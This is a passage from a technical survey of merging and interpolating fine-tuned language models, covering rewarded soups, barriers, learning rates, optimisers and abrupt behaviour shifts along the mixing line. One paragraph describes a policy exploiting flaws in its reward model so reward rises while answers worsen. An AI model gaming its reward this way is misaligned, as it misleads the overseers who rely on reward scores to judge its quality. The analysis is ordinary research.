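But a simple average of all five experts got much worse with longer training. It did best when the experts had trained for between a quarter and three quarters of the optimal length. By five times the optimal length, it had lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy on average across the four domains other than safety. On school-level maths problems, the 4-billion-weight model scored 61.6% before fine-tuning. The averaged model scored 64.8% when its experts had trained for a quarter of the optimal length, and 20.3% at five times that optimal length.

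Averaging all five experts can cause a large loss even when the barrier between pairs is fairly low, because the average of five isn't on the line between any two of them. Suppose the five updates are perpendicular and have equal length l. The squared distance from one expert is l² to the starting model, 0.5l² to the midpoint between it and another expert, and 0.8l² to the average of all five. If each domain's score fell in proportion to the squared distance from its expert, the midpoint would keep half of that expert's improvement over the starting model, while the average of five would keep only a fifth.

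Dilution alone would leave the merged model better than the starting model, so it can't explain a score of 20.3%. Even when the experts had trained for the optimal length, the merged model scored only 45.6% on maths, below the starting model's 61.6%. The other four experts' updates must have damaged the model's maths. But this could happen without a barrier if those experts are bad at maths themselves. The maths expert scored 78.0%. If the other four averaged a made-up 35%, the mean of the five experts' scores would be 43.6%, and the merged model would be slightly above the chord.

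The barrier also doesn't measure the experts' own decline. Past the optimal training length, an expert's loss on new examples rises, and the barrier formula compares mixtures with these worse experts. If the experts and the mixture get worse by the same amount, the barrier stays the same while accuracy falls. Kozodoi and colleagues report the experts' accuracy only at the optimal length, so it is hard to separate the experts' decline from damage caused by merging.

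If the loss is measured per token in natural-log units, as is usual, a rise of 0.35 means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about 30%. A maths solution might be 200 tokens long, and a single wrong step can spoil the answer, so this seemingly moderate rise in loss could cause a large drop in accuracy.

### Do unequal endpoints inflate the barrier?

Kozodoi and colleagues subtract the mean of the two endpoint losses, which gives a false barrier when those losses are unequal. How much this matters depends on which examples they used to measure the loss, which they don't specify.

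On maths examples alone, the code expert would probably have a much higher loss than the maths expert. If the gap between them were 0.7 and the loss changed linearly along the path, the measured barrier would be 0.35. More training would probably specialise each expert further and widen the gap, so the barrier would appear to rise steadily even if none existed. Using equal numbers of examples from both domains should bring the endpoint losses closer together, which would make a measured barrier of 0.35 more trustworthy.

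The formula can also understate a barrier. Suppose the endpoint losses are 1.0 and 1.7, and the loss jumps to 1.7 as soon as the mixture leaves the first endpoint. The formula still gives 0.35, but the loss rises almost 0.7 above the chord. A value of 0.35 could therefore mean a barrier of anywhere from zero to almost 0.7, measured against the chord. Kozodoi and colleagues could settle this by plotting the loss on each domain separately against λ.

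Their explanation of why the barrier stayed low is also uncertain. They credit LoRA, but had no fully fine-tuned experts for comparison. Qin and colleagues instead found that adapters connected less well than full fine-tuning, and suggest that more trainable weights help. Rame and colleagues mention similar suggestions in earlier work. But the two kinds of adapter differ, and none of these experiments changed only the number of trainable weights.

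### Does overtraining always harm the mixture?

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in *Less is More*, using T5 and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. According to Kozodoi and colleagues' summary, overtrained experts made the merged models worse with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Horoi and colleagues attribute the harm to experts memorising difficult examples late in training, which are then forgotten in merging.

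In both papers, simple averaging worked best with experts trained for less than their optimal length. The results differ for TIES and DARE, methods that remove some of the weight changes before combining the rest. TIES drops the smallest changes and resolves cases where experts change a weight in opposite directions, while DARE drops changes at random and enlarges those that remain. Horoi and colleagues found that overtraining made both methods worse. Kozodoi and colleagues found that TIES did best with overtrained experts, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than with experts trained for the optimal length, and that a combination of DARE and TIES did slightly better with them.

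Kozodoi and colleagues suspect that LoRA's rank (the number of columns in B) explains part of the disagreement. They used a rank of 16, compared with 8 in the earlier paper, which found that overtraining did less harm at higher ranks. They also used larger models and a constant learning rate, and any of these differences could be the cause.

The simple averaging results matter most for rewarded soups, which are weighted averages. The safety results are especially relevant because a harmlessness reward encourages something close to refusing harmful requests. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the simple average refused 25.5% of harmful requests when the experts trained for the optimal length and 6.0% when they trained for five times that length. TIES merging produced a refusal rate of 68.5% at three times the optimal length. The safety expert's update had only a fifth of the weight in the simple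 average, so a soup of two policies would probably preserve more of that update.

### A high learning rate in both runs

A high learning rate can make averaging the two models more useful, as long as both runs use the same rate and training stays stable. This can happen even though a high rate moves each model further at each step, which might seem likely to create a barrier.

Much of the interest in this question goes back to model soups, which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2022. A model soup averages the weights of several models trained on the same task with different settings, and it can be more accurate and robust than a single model. They also proposed a greedy version, which adds a model only if doing so improves the soup's score on held-out examples.

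Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, studied how training settings affect the benefit of merging. In most of their experiments, two copies of a network shared the early part of training and then continued separately. They measured how much more accurate the midpoint was than the individual copies. If this difference is positive and the copies are equally accurate, the midpoint's accuracy is above the chord.

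Their main finding is that learning rate and batch size act together, through the amount of noise in training. Each step uses a small random batch of examples, so it goes partly in a random direction. Smaller batches give noisier directions, and a higher learning rate follows each direction further. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, adds to the effect. For plain stochastic gradient descent, the noise is roughly proportional to

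η / ( B · (1 − m) )

where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and m is the momentum. Doubling the learning rate and doubling the batch size therefore leave the noise about the same.

They changed one setting at a time in ResNet-18, an image classifier, on a dataset with 100 classes of small pictures. The typical gain was larger in the noisier runs:

| Setting | Less noise | Gain | More noise | Gain |
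|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.2 points | 0.2 | 1.2 points |
| Batch size | 256 | Almost none | 16 | 1.0 point |
| Momentum | Low or none | 0.2 points | 0.9 | 1.0 point |

Too much noise reduces the gain again. Raising the learning rate made the gain larger with batches of 128 or 256, but smaller with batches of 16, which are already noisy. A learning rate that was too high made merging fail even though the copies shared a start, which contradicts the claim that a shared start is the only condition for connectivity.

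A small gain doesn't imply a barrier, though. Zhang, Theus and colleagues found that the two copies' internal features were more alike when training had less noise. Averaging copies that are almost the same can neither help nor hurt much. For someone who wants to blend two rewards, a smooth line between the policies may matter more than a gain in the middle.

The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning. Zhang, Theus and colleagues trained copies of a pretrained image model to classify satellite photographs, with learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.0001. The gain from merging was four times as large at the highest rate as at the lowest. But the highest rate also produced the worst individual models, so the best merged model came from an intermediate rate of 0.00003. They note that Wortsman and colleagues had also found moderate rates best.

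Their evidence from language models is limited. They trained a two-layer GPT model on simple children's stories for 200,000 steps, splitting off pairs of copies during training and training each copy for another 20,000 steps. The midpoint between two copies gained more at a learning rate of 0.001 than at 0.0001. This agrees with the results from image models, but the model is too small to show what would happen with LLaMA.

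If momentum was the same in both assistant experiments, the formula would give Yang and colleagues' policies about 11 times as much noise as those of Rame and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues used much smaller batches. The best noise level for these models is unknown, so the extra noise could have helped or harmed the soups. The formula describes plain gradient descent, and the relation may differ for optimisers such as Adam. The formula also leaves out how much the gradient varies between examples, which could differ a lot between reward models.

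### Different learning rates in the two runs

Qin and colleagues trained one T5 copy at a learning rate of 0.0001 and the other at either 0.00005 or 0.0005. Fully fine-tuned copies stayed connected in both cases, on MNLI and on SST-2. Copies trained with adapters sometimes connected poorly, and longer training sometimes made this worse. The pattern was the same when one copy used a batch size of 16 and the other used 8 or 32.

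Zhang, Theus and colleagues found a larger effect with two different tasks. They fine-tuned copies of an image model on two sets of aerial and satellite photographs, then added scaled versions of both updates to the starting weights. The best results came from pairs where both copies had used similar, moderately high learning rates. Copies trained at higher rates combined less well with copies trained at other rates, and those trained at 0.0001, the highest stable rate, combined worst.

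Different update lengths may explain much of this. A copy trained at five times the learning rate can move up to five times as far. If the two updates are perpendicular, with lengths of 1 and 5, the midpoint is about 2.5 from each copy. That is half the distance the second copy moved in training but two and a half times the distance the first copy moved, so the midpoint could easily lose everything the first copy learned.

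In that case, the useful mixtures may all be close to the copy with the shorter update. An experimenter who tests only λ = 0.5 would find a poor model and might report a barrier, even if λ = 0.1 gives a good compromise. The same problem can arise when both runs use the same learning rate, because reward models use different scales. For example, one reward may have a much wider range than the other and so outweigh the KL penalty. Reporting the length of both updates would make this easy to spot.

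### Different optimisers

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two optimisers. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes its update about equally strong in every direction. The two produce different weights. In one layer of a GPT-2 model, a few directions dominated the matrix trained with AdamW, while the matrix trained with Muon was more even across directions.

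They trained small GPT-2 models independently on five text datasets, then aligned pairs with a method based on that of Theus and colleagues. The barrier on the straight line, measured against the chord, was 0.26 to 0.45 between two models trained with AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 between two trained with Muon. Muon's average barrier was lower on all five datasets, but usually only slightly. They also joined an AdamW model to a Muon model by a path with one learned bend, and the loss stayed fairly stable along it.

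Zhang, Kim and colleagues also prove that the choice of optimiser can matter in principle. For a network with two hidden units, they construct a dataset where AdamW and Muon favour solutions in separate regions. Any path between the two regions, straight or curved, reaches a loss of at least ½. But in networks with one hidden layer and enough units, the solutions that each optimiser favours form a connected set.

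These models had no shared training, so the results are only weak evidence about policies that start from one SFT model. The comparison of evolution strategies with GRPO described earlier is more relevant. Those two methods differ more than AdamW and Muon do, yet the resulting models had no significant barrier between them, although the test used only five points on the line between the models. Using one optimiser for both policies is a sensible precaution, but there is no good evidence yet that using two would cause a barrier when both policies start from the same model.

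Kozodoi and colleagues' figure of 0.35 is about as large as the barriers between GPT-2 models that were trained independently and then aligned. The comparison is rough because the datasets, models and formulas differ, but it is another reason to doubt that 0.35 is moderate.

### What changes under RLHF?

No experiment described so far varies both training length and learning rate for policies trained on different reward models, so we have to infer the effect of RLHF from how it differs from supervised fine-tuning. Some of those differences are reasons to expect a higher barrier, and others are reasons to expect a lower one.

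In RLHF, each policy trains on its own answers, so the two policies' training data become less alike as the policies diverge. For example, if one reward favours short answers, the policy trained on it soon sees few long ones. This could push the policies apart faster than in supervised fine-tuning, where the examples stay the same. But different data doesn't cause a barrier by itself. Qin and colleagues split MNLI in half, trained one T5 copy on each half, and found that the copies connected well with both full fine-tuning and adapters.

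Horoi and colleagues argue that overtrained experts merge badly because they memorise difficult examples. If they are right, overtraining might harm merging less in RLHF, where the policy trains on fresh answers and so has no fixed answer to memorise for each prompt.

The KL penalty could limit the effect of long training. With a fixed reference model and a fixed β, the objective has a best policy, given by the formula in the first section. Once the policy gets close to it, further training should change its answers little, though its weights may still drift in directions that hardly affect the answers. A larger β should keep the policy closer to the SFT model, so training length probably matters most when the penalty is weak. It may also matter more in methods like *WARP*, where the reference model moves during training.

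The main risk in a long training run is that the policy learns to exploit flaws in its reward model, so the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. This resembles the overtraining in Kozodoi and colleagues' experiments, but there the loss on held-out examples rises, which reveals the problem. In RLHF, the reward may keep rising even on held-out prompts, because the same flawed reward model scores the answers.

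This could make a dip in reward misleading. Suppose the first policy scores 1.0 on its own reward, with 0.3 coming from a trick that fools the reward model and the rest from good answers. The second policy scores 0.2 on the same reward without any tricks, so the midpoint of the chord is 0.6. If the even mixture keeps half of the genuine improvement but loses the trick completely, it scores 0.45. That is 0.15 below the chord, even though the mixture's genuine quality is exactly halfway between that of the two policies. A barrier measured after long training could therefore mean that averaging removed such a trick.

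Conversely, both policies may learn a kind of bad answer that both reward models overrate, and the rewards would then be high all along the line between them. The outside quality measure recommended earlier therefore matters more in long runs, where reward and answer quality have had more time to diverge.

The best simple averages in Kozodoi and colleagues' experiments came from experts that had not yet reached their own best performance. If the same is true of RLHF, each policy's highest-reward checkpoint would come too late in training to produce a good average, and developers may need to use earlier checkpoints. Teams could test this without new training by saving checkpoints from both runs and interpolating between pairs from the same stage.

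## Can behaviour change abruptly where the average reward does not dip?

Every barrier measure so far averages a score over many prompts. The average can stay on the chord while the answers to individual prompts change completely between one value of λ and the next. This matters to anyone who uses λ as a slider, because users read individual answers.

### How a small shift becomes a jump

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible at some point in an answer. Token A leads token B by 0.2 in the first policy and trails it by 0.2 in the second. If the gap changes linearly along the line, it is 0.2 − 0.4λ, and the probability of sampling A instead of B is

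1 / ( 1 + exp( −(0.2 − 0.4λ) ) )

This falls from 0.55 to 0.45, which few people would notice. But many systems use greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit. Greedy decoding picks A at every λ below 0.5 and B at every λ above it. Other systems divide the logits by a number called the temperature before sampling, and a low temperature gives something in between:

| Chance of token A | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
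|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 55% | 52% | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 100% | Tie | 0% | 0% |

The logits are the same in every row, so the jump comes from the decoding rule, not the weights. Ordinary sampling can also switch quickly if both policies are very confident. If A's logit leads by 20 at one end of the line and trails by 20 at the other, the chance of sampling A falls from 90% to 10% over 11% of the line.

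Suppose the first reward gives 1 to the answer that starts with A and 0 to the answer that starts with B. Under greedy decoding, the reward on this prompt is 1 until the midpoint and 0 after it. Just past the midpoint, the reward is 0.5 below the chord, which is a large violation of the connectivity condition. But other prompts may switch at different points, such as λ = 0.1 or λ = 0.8. If the switching points are spread evenly along the line, 30% of the prompts have switched by λ = 0.3 and 70% by λ = 0.7, so the average reward lies exactly on the chord even though the reward on each prompt drops abruptly from 1 to 0.

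The jumps show up in the average only if many prompts switch at about the same λ. If they all switch between 0.4 and 0.6, the average is already 0 at λ = 0.6, while the chord's value there is 0.4.

### When the first words decide the rest

A language model generates one token at a time, each based on the text so far, so a change in the opening words can change the whole answer. If someone asks how to pick a lock, an answer that opens with "Sorry" will probably continue as a refusal, while one that opens with "First" will probably give instructions. Even if two policies differ only slightly in their logits for that opening word, greedy decoding could produce a refusal on one side of some λ and instructions on the other.

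Qwen3 language models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes. To get a direct answer, the chat software starts the reply with an empty reasoning block. Qwen3's developers trained the models to respond to this block, so this shows only that a few opening tokens can select between two kinds of answer in one set of weights. Reward-tuned policies may not depend on their opening words this strongly.

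If an answer can be one of several kinds, the average reward doesn't reveal how often each kind occurs. Suppose a harmlessness reward gives 1 to a refusal, ½ to a cautious partial answer and 0 to full instructions, while a helpfulness reward does the reverse. The first policy produces these answers 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and the second 1%, 9% and 90%. Three quite different compromises then get the same two average rewards:

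| | Refusal | Partial answer | Full instructions | Average on each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a policy at random for each prompt | 45.5% | 9% | 45.5% | 0.5 |
| Mixing the two policies' log-probabilities equally | 34% | 32% | 34% | 0.5 |
| Always giving a partial answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |

By the formula in the first section, the second row is the ideal policy for the equally weighted sum of the rewards. It gives more partial answers than the random choice because both policies give them moderate probability. Someone who sets the slider to the middle probably wants something like the third row, but a plot of average reward against λ looks the same for all three.

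### Eleven summaries of one article

The Malawi news summaries, mentioned earlier because they mix up who arrested whom, are the only example of this kind from policies trained on different reward models. Rame and colleagues printed one summary for each of 11 values of λ, from the completeness policy at λ = 0 to the faithfulness policy at λ = 1.

| λ | What happened | Number killed | Vampires mentioned | No-go zones mentioned |
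|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | Mobs "have been killing people" | Not given | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 | Mobs "have killed" people | Nine | No | Yes |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | Mobs "have arrested and killed" suspects | Not given | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 | Mobs "have arrested" suspects, with deaths | Not given | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 | Mobs "have arrested" suspects, with deaths | Not given | Yes | No |
| 0.9 | Violence caused panic and death; authorities make arrests | Not given | Only as a belief | No |
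| 1 | Violence caused panic and death | Not given | No | No |

The claim that nine people died appears only in the summaries at λ = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and not in those of either original policy. Those three summaries also omit the vampires, which were the reason for the killings, but the summary at λ = 0.5 mentions them again. A gradual blend of the two original summaries would not add one detail and drop another for a short stretch of the line.

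The wording fits the token example well. The first nine summaries all begin "Malawi vigilante mobs have", and the fifth word changes from "been" to "killed" to "arrested" as λ rises. A number follows naturally after "killed", while "been killing people" leads more naturally to a description of those people. The last two summaries differ from the rest at the third word, which is "violence" instead of "mobs".

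All 11 summaries are fluent, except that five stop mid-sentence, presumably at the length limit. The perplexity described earlier changed gradually over the same range of λ, so it did not reveal these shifts. The death toll may be correct, but the table doesn't include the article, so it can't be checked. The completeness policy's own summary is one of the five that stop early, and it might have included the death toll if the length limit had been higher.

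The summaries at λ = 0 and λ = 0.1 match word for word, which suggests greedy decoding or a fixed random seed. If each λ were sampled with a fresh seed, some of the differences could be due to chance. The summaries are also all of one article, which Rame and colleagues chose to illustrate that mixtures stay coherent. This example is useful for seeing what a jump can look like, but not for estimating how common such jumps are.

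### From direct answers to long reasoning

Mixtures of models that answer in visibly different ways provide better numbers. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* interpolates between two versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, an instruction-tuned model that answers fairly directly and a reasoning model that first writes out a long train of thought. The paper tests mixtures on five sets of maths problems and reports a "Think" figure for each, apparently the percentage of answers that contain explicit thinking. This figure is 0 for the instruction-tuned model and 100 for the reasoning model.

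| λ | Accuracy on school-level maths | Tokens per answer on school-level maths | "Think" on school-level maths | Average accuracy on all five sets | Average "Think" on all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.3% | 349 | 0 | 78.4% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 94.0% | 383 | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 95.1% | 1,084 | 83 | 85.3% | 64 |
| 0.7 | 95.4% | 1,222 | 100 | 89.9% | 100 |
| 1 | 95.5% | 1,510 | 100 | 88.2% | 100 |

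On the school-level problems, accuracy stays within 1.5 percentage points along the whole line. But the model goes from never thinking to always thinking, with nearly all of that change between λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.7. Average accuracy across all five sets is close to the chord at λ = 0.3 and above it at 0.5 and 0.7, so a search for barriers would find none.

At λ = 0.5, the average answer is 1,084 tokens long, but few answers may be close to that length. If 83% of the answers were as long as those at λ = 0.7 and the other 17% as short as those at λ = 0.3, the average would be 1,079 tokens. This suggests a mixture of long and short answers rather than medium-length ones. The fit is worse on MATH-500, a harder set, where the same calculation gives 3,865 tokens and the true average is 3,213, so the answers themselves must also change somewhat.

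The model's internal state seems to change more gradually than its behaviour. The paper examines activations at the token that opens the thinking block, for 50 problems. The main direction of variation in these activations had a correlation of 0.974 with λ. One would expect this if smoothly changing logits cross a threshold, as in the example with tokens A and B.

The paper also argues that the two models are linearly connected because their weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. This is weak evidence, because two fine-tuned copies of one model normally have nearly parallel weights, as the *WARP* policies do, whether or not a barrier separates them. The accuracies of the mixtures are much stronger evidence.

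A second pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, has a similar transition, with an average "Think" figure of 0 at λ = 0.3, 18 at 0.5 and 79 at 0.7. The average accuracy is above the chord at all three points. But on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the midpoint scores 20.0%, the same as the direct model and below the chord's 31.7%, although it writes 15,330 tokens per answer, against 1,470 for the direct model and 17,887 for the reasoning model. The shortfall from the chord is three or four problems and could be noise, but it is not visible at all in the average over five problem sets.

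These pairs differ in much more than their reward, because their developers trained them on different examples, with different methods, to produce answers in different formats. Two policies that start from one SFT model and differ only in their reward models may well not switch as dramatically. The results therefore establish that a mixture of language models can change how it answers within a short stretch of the line while average accuracy rises smoothly, but not that rewarded soups do so.

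### Equal scores and separate groups

In the examples so far, behaviour changes but there is little or no barrier. Text classifiers provide an example of the opposite, where a barrier separates models that perform almost the same on an ordinary test. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied 248 copies of BERT, each fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with a new output layer. Copies trained on the same task differed only in their random seed.

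The 100 copies trained on MNLI, the sentence-pair task from the previous section, came from McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). All scored near 84%, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. To find out how the copies reached their answers, Juneja and colleagues used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that simple shortcuts fail. For example, "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat" share most of their words, but the second doesn't follow from the first.

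Researchers interpolated between every pair of models in steps of 0.1 and measured the loss on 512 ordinary examples. For each pair, they took every segment of the line between the two models and recorded the largest rise in loss above a straight line joining the losses at the segment's ends. They then grouped the models by this measure. On MNLI, they found a large group and a small one of 12 models. Models in the same group were well connected, while lines between the groups had large loss barriers, where accuracy also fell.

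| Task | Models | Ordinary test, larger and smaller group | Harder test, larger and smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 100 | 84.4% and 83.9% | 30.1% and 9.6% |
| Duplicate questions (F1) | 100 | 0.879 and 0.872 | 0.436 and 0.424 |
| Grammatical acceptability (Matthews correlation) | 48 | 0.601 and 0.600 | 0.537 and 0.576 |

F1 and the Matthews correlation also measure how well a classifier does, and higher is better for both. On MNLI, the smaller group mostly ignored word order and judged sentences by the words they shared, while the larger group was more sensitive to sentence structure. The two groups differ by half a percentage point in ordinary accuracy and by 20 points on the harder test. The difference on the harder test is much smaller for duplicate questions, and the smaller group for grammatical acceptability is a single model.

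Juneja and colleagues also joined the two MNLI groups by curved paths along which the ordinary loss stayed almost constant, but the loss on HANS rose to a peak partway along. This is direct evidence that the average loss can stay flat while the way models judge sentences changes greatly, and a test on ordinary examples would miss that change. The paths don't describe a soup, though, because they are not straight.

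More training did not bring the groups together. On the duplicate-question task, models near the centre of either group moved further into it, and only those near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger group.

### Planted shortcuts

Juneja and colleagues had to infer what their models relied on. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) controlled this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* by adding a small box to photographs, in a position that indicated the correct label. An image classifier could then learn to use the box's position and ignore the object.

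They first trained one network on images with the box and another on images without it. They found no straight path of low loss between the two, even after aligning the networks' units. They found curved paths, but the loss along them stayed low only on the kind of images used to find them. These networks shared no training, so the barrier between them is weak evidence about fine-tuning.

In a closer test, Lubana and colleagues trained a network on images with the box, fine-tuned it on images without the box, and interpolated between the networks from before and after fine-tuning. At small and medium learning rates there was no barrier, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the box. Barriers appeared at a large learning rate. They also appeared at any learning rate if the box had revealed the label in every original image. In both cases the network had also changed what it relied on.

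They then designed a fine-tuning method that creates a barrier between the new network and the old one, and also trains the network to treat images with and without the box alike. In this comparison, 60% of the original training images had the box, and each method fine-tuned on 2,500 images without it. Ordinary fine-tuning used a small learning rate.

| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after the barrier method |
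|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Correct box on a picture of something else | 90.1% | 8.8% |

On images with no box, the two networks perform almost equally well. The other rows show that one mostly uses the box and the other mostly ignores it. The barrier itself seems to matter in at least some cases. On a dataset with 100 classes, the full method reduced accuracy on the swapped images to 14.6%, but accuracy was still 81.6% without the part that creates the barrier.

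From these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight path connects two trained networks, the networks rely on different features of the input. They prove this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Networks that rely on different features may still be connected, so the lack of a barrier between a completeness policy and a faithfulness policy does not show that they summarise in the same way.

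### How far do classifiers speak for reward-tuned models?

Both sets of experiments are good evidence against the claim by Rame and colleagues that models need only share a pretrained start to be linearly connected. But on the MNLI and duplicate-question tasks, each BERT model started with its own random output layer, much like the adapters with different starting weights in the previous section. When Juneja and colleagues trained the output layer alone before training the rest of the network, the barriers became much smaller. A policy in RLHF keeps the SFT model's output layer, so it should avoid this problem.

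However, random output layers can't be the whole explanation. The 48 models for grammatical acceptability apparently started with identical output layers and differed only in data order, yet one had substantial barriers to the others. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim, though it is only one model.

BERT also had less pretraining than later models. Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI test with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture and longer pretraining, and found no clear groups. Longer pretraining did not remove the barriers, which were about as large as among the BERT models. These barriers are hard to reconcile with the results of Qin and colleagues, who found no significant drop between fully fine-tuned T5 models on the same task. One possible reason for the difference is that T5 outputs its label as text and needs no new output layer.

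The BERT models may also have moved further than most reward-tuned policies. The duplicate-question models trained for roughly 37,500 steps (three passes over about 400,000 pairs in batches of 32) at a peak learning rate of 0.00002. Allowing for the learning rate's rise and decay, the previous section's rough ceiling on movement is about 0.4 per weight. This is around 20 times the ceiling for the assistant policies in *Rewarded soups*, but only twice the ceiling for Yang and colleagues' policies. Models in different groups were also further apart in weight space, so the effects of distance and strategy are hard to separate.

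Two other differences make barriers more plausible for reward-tuned models. A classifier chooses one label from a short list, whereas a policy writes a whole answer and can do so in many more ways. The BERT models for each task also split into groups despite sharing the same data and objective, while two different reward models can push their policies towards different strategies from the first training step.

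## What can be done when the straight line fails?

Some fixes for a soup that performs poorly need no new training. These include trying other values of λ, averaging the LoRA products instead of the factors, interpolating along an arc, pruning the updates, and going back to earlier checkpoints. Other options take more computation, such as training extra policies, training the mixtures themselves, following a curve between the models, rearranging one network's units to match the other's, or mixing predictions instead of weights.

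### Adding a waypoint

Rame and colleagues tried the simplest of these in image captioning. They trained one policy on each reward and a third on a mix of both, then interpolated from the first policy to the third and from the third to the second. For two rewards, this requires one extra training run and storing one extra set of weights.

The path now passes through a model from scalarised training, so it matches scalarised training at that point. It should improve nearby mixtures too. In the earlier example with two parameters, each reward is ten times as sensitive as the other to one of the parameters. For a user who puts 75% of the weight on the first reward, the best plain soup has a weighted score of 0.81. A path through the best model for equally weighted rewards reaches 0.92, and the highest score any model can reach is 0.93.

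A waypoint is less certain to remove a barrier. If it were halfway between the two policies, each half of the path would be half as long as the original line, and the limit on how far a mixture can fall below the chord (κD²/8) would shrink to a quarter. But each training run also moves the weights in its own random directions. In the *WARP* experiments, even two policies trained on the same reward had perpendicular updates. If the waypoint's update is perpendicular to the other two and equally long, each segment of the path is as long as the original line, and performance could dip along either one.

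Starting the extra run from the even soup instead of the SFT model would probably keep the waypoint closer to both policies. This only makes sense if the soup's answers are still good enough to train it on.

### Mixing the rewards before training

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, also train on mixed rewards, but they use the resulting policies as the endpoints. With two rewards, the policies train on

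h₁ = βR₁ + (1−β)R₂

h₂ = (1−β)R₁ + βR₂

where β is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. To choose β, they train policies with each value for 20% of the usual steps and keep the value whose mixtures have the best hypervolume. They then train the final policies with PPO. For a user who gives the second reward a weight of μ, the share of the second policy is

λ = ( μ − (1−β) ) / ( 2β − 1 )

This makes the policies' reward weights average out to the user's. When β = 0.6, a μ of 0.5 gives λ = 0.5, and a μ of 0.6 gives λ = 1, which is the second policy. A μ of 1 gives λ = 3, which is three times the second policy's parameters minus twice the first's. If a user can choose among 11 evenly spaced values of μ, only 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give mixtures on the line between the two policies, and the other eight give mixtures beyond its ends.

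The last step moves the merged model 10% to 50% further from the SFT model, with the exact amount chosen on validation data. With two rewards, the trial runs take as much compute as 1.2 full runs, so the total is about 3.2 runs, compared with two for a rewarded soup. Every run also requires both reward models.

Xie and colleagues motivate Bone Soup with two quadratic rewards of different shapes. For a user who weights the rewards equally, the even rewarded soup scores −3.5, while the even Bone Soup comes within 0.001 of the best possible score, −2.6. Both figures assume that training finds the exact peaks. Most of the rewarded soup's shortfall comes from mixing the models evenly (λ = 0.5), since it scores −2.86 at λ = 0.71. Bone Soup also does worse for users who care about only one reward. If that is the first reward, they get a model that scores −0.87 on it, while a policy trained on that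 reward alone scores 0.

Bone Soup performed better on every pair of rewards tested. Xie and colleagues calculate hypervolume so that higher is better, unlike in the news-summary comparison described earlier.

| Rewards | Model | Rewarded soup | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | Llama-2 7B | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpful, humorous | Llama-2 7B | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithful, preferred summaries | Llama-2 7B | 0.61 | 1.12 |
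| Factual, relevant | T5-large | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Complete, relevant | T5-large | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factual, complete | T5-large | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The advantage held across three random seeds on the T5 tasks, and Bone Soup also did better when GPT-4 judged factuality and relevance. But the cause of the advantage is unclear. Bone Soup's final step, a move away from the SFT model, improved its results for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Xie and colleagues describe this step only as part of their method. Rewarded soups might benefit from the same step, because plain averaging shortens the update.

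Another part of Bone Soup's advantage may come from more stable training, which could produce better individual policies. When Xie and colleagues trained a policy on factuality alone, its KL rose quickly and reached the limit at which they stop training. With mixed rewards, the policies trained for longer and ended up more factual, even though factuality had less weight.

The formula for λ also matters. When Xie and colleagues kept the same policies but set λ equal to μ, the mixtures did worse than rewarded soups on the factuality and completeness pair, and only slightly better on the other two T5 pairs.

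Bone Soup does not test for a barrier, because most of its mixtures can lie outside the segment between the two policies. Extrapolating this far also magnifies any randomness in the two updates. If the updates are perpendicular and equally long, a mixture with weights of 3 and −2 is 3.6 times as far from the SFT model as either policy. A β close to 0.5 would make this much worse, since at β = 0.51 a μ of 1 would need λ = 25.5.

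### Training the mixtures themselves

Rewarded soups and Bone Soup both rely on mixtures that were not themselves trained. In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) instead train one model for many trade-offs at once, by combining multi-task training with parameter-efficient fine-tuning. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes their method as feeding the reward weights into the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens.

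The simplest version of this idea keeps two sets of weights and draws a random μ at each training step. It mixes the weights in that proportion, samples answers from the mixture, and scores them with the same mix of rewards. The objective is

max over θ₁ and θ₂ of E_μ [ J_μ( (1−μ)θ₁ + μθ₂ ) ]

where J_μ is the RLHF objective for the reward (1−μ)R₁ + μR₂. By the chain rule, θ₁ receives 1−μ times the gradient at the mixture, and θ₂ receives μ times that gradient. If the reward dips in the middle of the line, J_μ is low there, so training pushes both sets of weights to remove the dip. It also calibrates the slider, because the mixture at λ = μ trains on the reward with that weight.

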